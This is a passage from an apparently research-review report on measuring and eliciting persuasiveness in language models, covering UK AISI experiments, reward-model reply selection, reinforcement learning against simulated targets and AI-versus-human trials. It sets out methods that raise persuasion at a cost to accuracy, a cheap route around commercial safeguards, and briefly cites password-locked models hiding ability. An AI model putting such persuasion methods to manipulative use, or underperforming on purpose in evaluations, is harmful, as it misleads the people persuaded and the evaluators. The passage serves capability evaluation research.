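A model might also fail to persuade because it misunderstands what people tell it. Gong and colleagues compared reasoning and chat models on three multiple-choice tests of theory of mind. The hardest, HiToM, has questions about nested beliefs, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla will look for a pepper. DeepSeek-R1 answered 55% correctly, compared with 69% for its chat counterpart, V3. But o3 scored 75% to GPT-4o's 61%, and thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score while lowering that of the smaller Qwen3-8B. Chat models scored higher in every pairing on the second test, ToMATO, and the reverse was true on the third, ToMBench.

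Gong and colleagues then varied o3's reasoning effort. On HiToM, its accuracy fell from 84% at the lowest effort to 69% at the highest. On the other two tests, effort made no real difference. They see this as evidence that long reasoning about minds leads to errors, but a token limit could be a simpler explanation. They limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or about 2,048 tokens, so some of its wrong answers may be unfinished. If the limit also applied to o3's hidden reasoning, more effort would have left less room for an answer.

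Two of their other results fit both explanations. Qwen3-8B improved from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 55% to 69% when they removed the list of options. They say the model had been searching the list for a match instead of reasoning from the story. Each change could have prevented bad reasoning or left the model enough room to finish. Repeating the test with a limit of 25,000 tokens would help distinguish between these explanations.

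Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, avoided most of this problem by allowing up to 8,192 tokens. They varied thinking in 40 openly available models and seven closed ones, and studied how the models interpret everyday remarks. For example, if a woman says that some of her neighbours support a new charge, most listeners conclude that not all of them do, even though, logically, her remark would still be true if they all did.

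Thinking pushed most models towards the logical reading. It made 30 of the 40 open models less likely to draw the ordinary conclusion from "some", from "or", or from both. For "some", the drop was 51 points in Qwen3-32B and 21 in GPT-5. Qwen3-8B gave the ordinary reading 52% of the time when the researchers interrupted it after 128 tokens, but 1% of the time when it finished thinking. This resembles the problem Gong and colleagues suspect, in which a model loses a sensible first impression during long reasoning, although both readings of "some" are defensible. DeepSeek's V4 models instead became less literal with thinking.

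The same models often became better at understanding hints that depend on context. Suppose a campaigner asks a man whether he would vote for the charge, and he replies that he drives to work every day, meaning no. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers like this and by 10.7 points on figurative language. None of the 14 models that Kou and colleagues tested on that set got significantly worse. Recognising such a refusal probably matters more to a persuader than knowing the exact meaning of "some".

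### The effect of training alone

These experiments on thinking do not show whether reasoning training itself damages social skill. Kou and colleagues came closest to testing that. They took models whose developers publish the versions saved after each stage of training, and had every version answer without thinking, with the same prompt.

The base version of OLMo 3 gave the ordinary reading of "some" 76% of the time. This fell to 40% after the model learned to imitate written chains of reasoning, rose to 54% after preference training, and fell to 32% after reinforcement learning. But when the developers trained the same base model using only reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figure was 78%. In another family, Tülu 3, it fell from 46% to 14% during preference training and did not change during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. So rewarding correct answers does not by itself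 make a model more literal, but other parts of the training can, depending on the recipe.

The fully trained OLMo 3 also scored slightly higher than its base model on understanding indirect answers (75% against 67%). A general loss of social skill would have lowered this score.

Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case of a model that got worse with reasoning, with its negotiation score falling from 35.7 to 15.1. The reasoning version learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In a sample of transcripts, 34% of its reasoning went in loops, and in German games it sometimes mixed as many as eight languages. A model with these problems would do badly at most long tasks, so we can learn little about social skill from its low score.

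None of these studies tested persuasion before and after reasoning training. Researchers could do so with the public versions of OLMo 3 from just before and just after reinforcement learning. They would switch thinking off in both and have each argue the same cases with several thousand people. If the later version changed fewer minds, the training would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison with thinking on would show whether thinking makes up the loss.

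## How prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding change measured persuasiveness

Testers can raise or lower a model's persuasion score by rewriting its instructions, training it further or choosing among its replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports how much each of these changed people's opinions in the UK AISI experiments with 19 models. None was a dedicated reasoning model, so the results show how much a test's set-up matters, but not how a reasoning model would have scored.

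### The UK AISI experiments

The researchers ran three experiments with adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. The 707 political issues covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration, tax and defence.

Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for one side. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

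The models ranged from a version of Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 beta. The researchers gave most of the open models the same training in ordinary conversation to isolate the effect of size. They used the commercial models as sold. The study did not include DeepSeek-R1, o1 or o3-mini, although all three were available before the last experiment began in April 2025.

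### Eight instructions

In each persuasive conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The plain instruction told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares the other seven with the plain instruction, in points of opinion change averaged over all the experiments. The last column gives the number of checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

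| Instruction | What it asked for | Effect compared with the plain instruction | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Any of the other strategies, as the model saw fit | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Techniques from British parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Signs that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain | Nothing in particular | 0 | 4.3 |
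| Storytelling | Personal experiences and narratives | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeals to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Questions and listening first, arguments later | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Models moved opinion by 10.60 points when instructed to supply information, 27% more than the 8.34 points they achieved with the plain instruction. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the information instruction ranked first in three of the four rounds of conversations and second in the other.

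In the third experiment, the information instruction and deep canvassing differed by 6.3 points, while the most and least persuasive off-the-shelf models differed by 3.1 points. A tester could therefore change the result more by choosing a different instruction than by choosing a different model.

Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where the canvasser asks about a person's experience before making a case. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the method may suit people better than AI, since listeners may not believe a machine has much empathy. Short conversations may also have put it at a disadvantage, because a model that spends half of a nine-minute conversation asking questions has little time left to argue.

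The researchers think that information explains much of the difference. They had GPT-4o count checkable claims, such as how much traffic fell after a city introduced a congestion charge. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across everything they tested, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

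The kind of claim seems to matter too. In the third experiment, the norms instruction produced almost as many claims as the mixed instruction. But the norms instruction moved opinion 0.9 points less than the plain instruction, while the mixed instruction moved it 1.9 points more. Telling someone that 60% of voters support a charge may persuade them less than telling them how much faster the buses will run, although both can be checked.

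Models also responded very differently to the same instruction. The next table, from the third experiment, compares the information instruction with the average of the other seven. Half of the conversations used the method of selecting replies described below.

| Model | Opinion change, other instructions | Opinion change, information | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, information |
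|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.52 | 10.37 | 90% | 84% |
| Grok 3 beta | 9.00 | 11.81 | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.84 | 15.37 | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.49 | 15.51 | 82% | 72% |

GPT-4.5 gained 5 points from the information instruction, and the older GPT-4o gained less than 2. The newer GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than GPT-4.5 with the other instructions, but the two were equally persuasive with the information instruction. A tester who used only one kind of instruction could have misjudged which of the two was capable of more.

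### Selecting the most persuasive reply

The study also tested persuasion post-training, which aims to make a model more persuasive. The more successful method uses a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers built it by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how far a person's opinion would move. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew the size of that change.

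In a new conversation, the persuading model writes at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The reward model scores them all, and the person sees only the highest-scoring one. This selection doesn't change the persuading model's weights. Suppose someone objects to a congestion charge because they drive to work. One candidate might mention discounts for commuters, another might cite air pollution, and a third might express sympathy and ask a question. If the reward model predicts that the reply about discounts will persuade this person most, the person sees that reply.

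A simple formula shows what limits the gain. If the persuasive effects of the candidates and their scores follow a normal distribution, the average gain from choosing the best-scored reply is

gain = r × σ × m(k),

where σ is how much the candidates vary in persuasiveness, *r* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true effects, and m(k) is the average highest value among *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 candidates m(k) is about 1.63, and for 20 it is about 1.87. Going from 12 candidates to 20 therefore adds only 15% to the gain, but candidates that are half as varied cut it in half.

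Reply selection raised the effect of the two open models by 2.32 points on average. For the commercial models, the gain was only 0.63 points. There was no gain in the second experiment, which used 12 candidates, and a gain of 0.80 in the third, which used 20. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. That fits the formula, since a small σ would limit the gain however many candidates the model writes.

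The figures for individual models come from the supplement to Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The Llama and GPT-3.5 figures are from the second experiment, and the rest are from the third.

| Model | No persuasion training | Reply selection | Imitation of successful dialogues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 6.72 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 7.81 | 9.93 |
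| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | 8.89 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 3 beta | 9.05 | 9.66 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 | not tested | not tested |

Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

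But the reward model that chose the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. Anyone who wanted to run the whole system on a laptop would need a smaller reward model, which might predict less accurately, and thousands of conversations with real people to train it. A political consultancy could afford to collect these, but a lone fraudster probably couldn't, and would need someone else to publish a trained reward model.

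Reply selection could probably increase persuasiveness by more than the measured gain, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same instruction. The reward model could not choose between, say, a story and a statistic written under different instructions.

### Imitating successful conversations

The second method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained the open models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. The average gain was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Adding this training to reply selection brought no significant further gain.

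A possible reason is that some people started with weak opinions or would have agreed with almost anyone. Selecting 9,270 dialogues by how far people's opinions moved would then pick up many of these people along with the good arguments. The reward model's training data has the same noise, but it also includes unsuccessful conversations, so the model can learn which replies tend to go with larger changes of opinion.

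The quality of the examples also limited the possible gains. Most of the conversations in the first experiment were with the older GPT-4o, whose effect was under 9 points. Llama 3.1 405B already reached 7.6, so even perfect imitation of GPT-4o's usual style would have added only about a point. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that password-locked models stayed far below their hidden ability when they learned from a mediocre model.

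The imitation training raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive. So a tester who fine-tunes a reasoning model on successful dialogues and sees no gain in persuasiveness can't conclude that the model has reached its limit.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI's own training made more difference to GPT-4o's persuasiveness than the researchers' methods made to that of any commercial model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. Across all conversations in the third experiment, including those with reply selection, the newer version was ahead by 3.50 points. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, which OpenAI has not described in detail.

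Larger models also tended to be more persuasive. With each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points among open models that had the same conversational training, and by 1.59 points across all models. By that second estimate, a commercial model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would gain 3.19 points, slightly less than GPT-4o gained from an update. The commercial models alone showed no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 beta are probably much larger than GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

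If two versions of the same chat model can differ by more than 3 points, a similar gap between o1 and GPT-4o would be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The March 2025 update came too late to affect the early system cards, but it shows how far a score measured against "the latest GPT-4o" could shift when OpenAI updates that model.

### Conversation, static text and personal details

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved it by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's messages moved opinion by 6.9 points, and its conversations moved it by 3.6 points more. OpenAI's political test and ChangeMyView both use single texts, so they don't measure the added effect of conversation, which is an important part of a model's persuasiveness.

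Conversation's advantage over static messages may not last. When the researchers recontacted participants a month after the first experiment, GPT-4o's conversations still had an effect of 3.2 points, compared with 3.0 for its static messages. Each estimate has a margin of error of at least a point, so some difference may remain, but most of the original gap had disappeared. A test that measures opinions only right after the conversation can't detect this change.

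Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1. The researchers tried adding a participant's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt, fine-tuning models on dialogues that included personal details such as age, gender, education and party, and giving such details to the reward model. Testers who leave personalisation out will therefore understate a model's effect on political opinion only slightly. It may matter more for fraud, where knowing which bank someone uses could help more than knowing their age.

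### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations and judged 81% of them to be more accurate than not. The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The information instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 73% to 45% for Grok 3 beta. Reply selection lowered that share by 2.2 points in the open models. The newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

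False claims might have made the models more persuasive, or they might be a side effect of making more claims. When the researchers tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it changed opinion by 0.7 points less than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so the model may barely have followed the instruction. The experiment gives no sign that lying helps, but it is a weak test of how persuasive a model could be if it lied freely. It also covered ordinary political issues, where true evidence is easier to find than for the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues studied.

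### What the plain instruction would have missed

A tester who used only the plain instruction would have reported an effect of 8.34 points. The same models reached 10.60 points with the information instruction, so the tester would have missed 2.26 points, or 21% of the higher figure. Anyone can change a prompt, so the plain score understates the persuasive effect that even a user with almost no budget could get from these models.

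A tester who tried a more sophisticated strategy, such as deep canvassing, might have measured a smaller effect. Deep canvassing would have moved opinion by about 6.8 points on average, more than a third less than the information instruction did. Testing only static text would also have understated persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points with a static message, less than half the 15.5 points it achieved in conversation with the information instruction.

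The researchers also estimated the effect of combining every advantage. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, instruction, personalisation and training would work best, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They left each conversation out of the data used to make its own prediction, so that a lucky result could not raise it. These 500 conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

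The plain instruction's 8.34 points are only about half of 15.9, but much of that gap comes from using a better model rather than from elicitation. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o reached over 15 points with the information instruction, even though half of those conversations had no reply selection. For a strong model, a good instruction seems to provide most of the benefit, and more resource-intensive methods seem to add little.

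Finding the better instruction takes a large study. Judging by the margins of error in the third experiment, a tester would need about 750 people per instruction for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.26 points. With 100 people per instruction, the plain instruction would score higher than the information instruction about 15% of the time. Testers can avoid much of this testing by starting with the instruction that worked best here.

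### How far the results apply to reasoning models

The study doesn't show how much o1 or o3-mini would have gained from better instructions. Even among the models it tested, the gain from the information instruction ranged from under 2 points to 5, so applying the 27% average to a reasoning model would be a guess.

Reasoning models might gain less from the instruction to provide information because they already give people a lot of it, as o3 did in MindGames. But they may be better than chat models at recalling relevant evidence and fitting it to an objection, in which case the instruction would help them more.

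Reply selection could also work differently for reasoning models. A reasoning model may already compare several drafts before it answers, which would leave less for a reward model to improve. Or it may be good at judging whether a draft is correct but poor at judging whether people will like it, in which case a reward model trained on changes of opinion would compensate for that weakness.

A direct test would run one model with and without thinking, using the plain instruction and the information instruction in each mode. Detecting whether thinking changes the benefit of the information instruction by about 2 points would take roughly 1,500 people in each of the four groups, which is a small study by UK AISI's standards. The test would show whether a weak score with the plain instruction reflects the model's ability or the way the tester prompted it.

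The topics also limit how far the results apply. Britons often hold their political opinions loosely, and the model argued openly for its side. Supplying more facts may not help a model that has to hide its aim, as in MakeMeSay, or persuade a stranger to send money.

### Reinforcement learning against simulated targets

Neither of the study's training methods let the persuading model learn from its own successes and failures, as reinforcement learning does. Cheng and You, whose simulated listeners appeared earlier, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B. The model argued for claims from about 2,700 debates, and its reward was the change in the listener's position on the seven-point scale. They compared two algorithms, PPO, which limits how much the model can change in one step, and GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's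 average.

Llama 3.1 8B was the only listener during training. Over three rounds of conversation, training with either algorithm raised the average gain against it from 0.21 to 0.38. That is close to the 0.44 of Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than twenty times as large as the trained model. With a single message, the gain rose only from −0.01 to 0.03.

The improvement carried over to listeners not used in training. With PPO, the three-round gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen. What the model learned was therefore not specific to one listener, though all three listeners were small language models and may share some quirks. The trained model was still far behind DeepSeek-R1, which reached 1.27 against Llama without persuasion training.

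A more recent experiment produced larger gains. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to win agreement in settings such as healthcare, financial advice and personal relationships. A larger Qwen3 model played the target, with hidden instructions that gave it a specific reason to resist, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. If the persuader repeated the same strategy more than twice without progress, the target was supposed to become permanently resistant to that strategy.

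Liu and colleagues measured the target's attitude after every exchange, because a refusal at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message went wrong. Each time, they copied the conversation and asked the target three yes-or-no questions in the copy: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it now felt more open to the proposal. They read the probabilities the target assigned to "yes" and "no", then deleted the copy so that the questions could not affect the conversation.

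The attitude *B* is the average, over the three questions, of the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The reward for a message is half the change:

reward = (B after − B before) / 2.

Suppose the target gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.8 on every question, so *B* is −0.6. After the persuader asks about the target's worries, both probabilities become 0.5 and *B* becomes 0. That message earns a reward of 0.3, even though the target hasn't agreed to anything yet.

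The researchers combined these rewards with a judge model's score and a larger reward for the final decision. They tested the results on 120 new scenarios.

| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on the final decision only | 24.2% |
| The same, with the judge's score | 35.8% |
| The same, with attitude rewards at half weight | 52.5% |
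| The same, with attitude rewards at full weight | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on attitude rewards only | 19.2% |

At half weight, the attitude rewards let the algorithm learn even when all the attempts at a scenario ended the same way. At full weight, the model improved the target's attitude as much as it did at half weight but got far fewer agreements. An evaluation that measured only the target's attitude would have rated the two versions equally.

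The gap between 52.5% and 25.8% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the small model is more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5. All the untrained models received the same prompt, and the researchers don't report tuning it for each of them. The comparison is therefore between a model with extensive elicitation and models with very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 might have narrowed the gap with a prompt that described the target's likely objections.

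The trained model also did well against two targets not used in its training, though none of the targets was human. On 60 of the scenarios, it won full acceptance 75% of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5, more than any untrained persuader in that comparison.

Training changed how the model opened conversations. About 80% of its first messages contained an open question about the target's concerns, and it moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision later. In MindGames, by contrast, o1-preview argued before asking anything. Reinforcement learning on conversations may therefore correct a habit that training on mathematics does not discourage.

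It is less clear that starting with questions would help with people. Deep canvassing also starts with questions, and it was the least persuasive instruction in the UK AISI experiments. Agreeing to a medical appointment is a different task from changing one's mind about immigration. But the simulated targets had hidden objections that only questions could bring out, so the simulation was built to reward asking. A model trained on them may learn what works in the simulation and do no better, or even worse, with voters.

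One study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, *MADS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), does report a gain with real customers. The researchers had language models with different personalities talk to a sales agent while another model evaluated and improved the conversations, then trained small models on the resulting dialogues. In a real marketing campaign, the conversion rate rose from 1.83% to 2.24%, a relative increase of 22%, or about four more customers per thousand. Detecting a difference that small reliably takes about 19,000 people in each group. Academic laboratories usually can't run a test of that size, though a large company easily can.

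More realistic simulated targets would make the other results easier to interpret. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed after each message and judged simulated targets by how closely they reproduced those changes. Moore also built a target that explicitly records its beliefs and updates them step by step. If a persuader's gains against such a target matched its gains with people, developers could more confidently train models against it. Such a target would also make it easier to build a manipulative model.

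### Planning, memory and search

Reply selection is a simple scaffold that gives the model several attempts and picks one. Other scaffolds try to help the model plan. The most successful of these so far, used in MindGames, makes the model choose between asking and revealing, and it turned o1-preview from a poor player into a good one.

The mixed instruction in the UK AISI experiments described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them as the conversation went on. It was more persuasive than the plain instruction, but about 0.9 points less persuasive than telling the model to supply information. The study doesn't show why, but the models may have chosen the wrong strategies or switched between them too often. A reasoning model might choose better because it can consider the options before each reply.

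Memory has a clearer use in long conversations, where a scaffold could repeat the goal before each reply to prevent the drift that Kowal and colleagues saw. Some systems also model the other person. The system in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) estimates the user's personality at every turn and uses the estimate to choose its next move. Its reward is based on how much the user agrees to donate, with a penalty if the user later goes back on a commitment. Most persuasion tests end before anyone can back out, so their results don't distinguish firm agreement from agreement given out of politeness.

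Personalisation had only a small effect on political opinions, which is a reason not to expect too much from such a system. But the UK AISI researchers supplied personal details at the start, and a model that learns during the conversation may pick up more useful ones. For example, knowing that someone worries about getting to a night shift is more helpful than knowing that they are 45 and vote Labour.

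Web search could matter more, because information influenced opinion most and its main drawback was inaccuracy. The UK AISI researchers used search to check the models' claims afterwards. A model with search could look up local bus times or recent crime figures during the conversation, and might make fewer false claims. Deep research played OpenAI's two games without web access, its main tool, so the results don't show how well it would persuade people on a political issue with that access.

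## How current models perform against people

In studies with human participants, newer models persuade well, often better than trained human persuaders do. Most of these models can reason before they answer, but none of the studies compares the same model with reasoning on and off, so they don't show whether reasoning helped.

### Trials against debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments in which AI models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. Hackenburg also led the UK AISI experiments with 19 models, and the institute supported the new work.

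In the first three experiments, the researchers measured changes in opinion much as in the UK AISI study, except that some people talked with a human persuader instead of a model. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters. Experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

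The models were much more persuasive than the debaters and canvassers. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion 13.9 points more than the control conversation did and 6.0 points more than debaters did. In the third experiment, canvassers moved opinion 6.9 points more than the control did, and the models moved it 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

No individual persuader outperformed the models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation among persuaders of the same type was only about 0.7 points, so even a debater well above average would have been far behind the models. Debaters averaged fewer than 20 conversations each, which makes individual skill hard to measure.

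The researchers then gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The debaters still lost by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
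|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

Models are bad at hitting an exact word count, so the researchers adjusted the target every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the AI's average so far, and *p* is the share of its messages already collected. If the debaters averaged 55 words and the AI had averaged 70 over the first 40% of its messages, the new target would be (55 − 28) / 0.6 = 45 words. By the end, the AI's average would match the debaters'.

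### Why the models won

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it provides. Restricting the AI cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. People who talked with the restricted AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for how well they felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI almost disappeared.

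This agrees with the earlier UK AISI finding that information persuades, but it doesn't prove that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. The restriction changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A person who gets 294 words within a second also has less chance to think of an objection than one who waits a minute and a half for 54 words.

The human persuaders' choice of method doesn't explain why they were less persuasive than the AI. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was again 6.0 points.

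The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People could also barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern with o3 in MindGames. When people kept their own preferences, which o3 could not see, o3 revealed 5.1 facts per game, about twice as many as human persuaders, and asked fewer questions.

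### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations, because changing a rating on a survey costs people nothing. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023, competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this model because it had consistently performed best in the previous experiments. They instructed it to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had been effective in earlier research.

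People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Claude's estimated effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is more reliable, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1.

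In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that giving away part of a pound may reveal little about real donations. AppcoUK's record supports this objection. AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and canvassers who are good at persuading people to give £36 of their own money may not be especially good at persuading them to give 50 pence of a bonus.

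Most of the effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect suggests that participants had not just been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

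### Whether reasoning was on

According to Linch, the models in the opinion experiments were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Only GPT-4o is a chat model without reasoning training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks the two Claude models first and lists the other four as a group behind them. If GPT-4o performed about as well as the newer models in that group, reasoning can't have made an enormous difference. But the models also differ in size, age and developer, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

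Hackenburg and colleagues don't state in the main text whether reasoning was switched on. Most of the conversations probably involved little or no reasoning, because the delay was under a second and a model that reasons at length before each message usually takes longer than that to start replying. But if the researchers didn't count the time the model spent thinking, the delay isn't evidence of whether it reasoned.

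The restricted condition would be a good test of whether reasoning improves persuasion. The AI had to wait about 90 seconds before each message, so it could have used that time to think without adding any delay. It could also send only about 55 words, so it could not win by writing more. If thinking helps it choose better words, it should beat the coached debaters rather than draw with them again.

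A weak score on a simulated test may predict little about how a model performs against people. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games of MakeMeSay, a codeword game, and xAI took this as a reassuring sign. But it was also one of the models in the expert trials, where the AIs changed opinions in open argument and, Linch reports, outperformed the humans across the board.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested several recent models with more than one prompt, in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The models argued about the US minimum wage and about whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower, in-state college tuition. The study measured how much each conversation raised the share of people who took the model's side.

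The first experiment, in August 2025, compared four models with a real campaign video. On immigration, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the models raised it by 20.3 on average. Grok 4, which had won only 12% of its MakeMeSay games, had the smallest effect of the four, at 18.8 points, but still beat the video. The video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so part of the models' advantage may come from having people's attention for longer.

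GPT-4.1, a chat model, raised support by 19.0 points on immigration, almost the same as Grok 4. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 raised support by 12.7 points and GPT-4.1 by 11.7. Both differences could be due to chance. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, but the two models come from different companies, so comparing them can't show what reasoning contributed.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. Each received either a plain instruction to persuade or the information instruction from the UK AISI experiments.

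| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information instruction. The margins of error are wide, and chance could just about explain GPT-5's drop. But the information instruction also lowered GPT-4.1's effect in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The instruction that worked best for older models can therefore underelicit a newer one. To find out what GPT-5 can do, testers have to try several instructions on GPT-5 itself.

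Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 did well with the plain instruction because it often suggested something the person could do, such as signing a petition or calling a representative. People changed their opinions more in conversations that had more of these suggestions. But the models may have made them mainly to people who were already changing their minds, in which case the suggestions would be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

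Refusals had almost no effect on these results. In the second experiment, the researchers found only one conversation in which a model declined to argue its side. The main text doesn't report the models' reasoning settings. Of the studies that test a current or recent model against people, only the one by Moore and colleagues uses a model that is clearly reasoning, and it has no chat model for comparison.

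### Earlier studies that found parity

A year earlier, the evidence looked much less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates.

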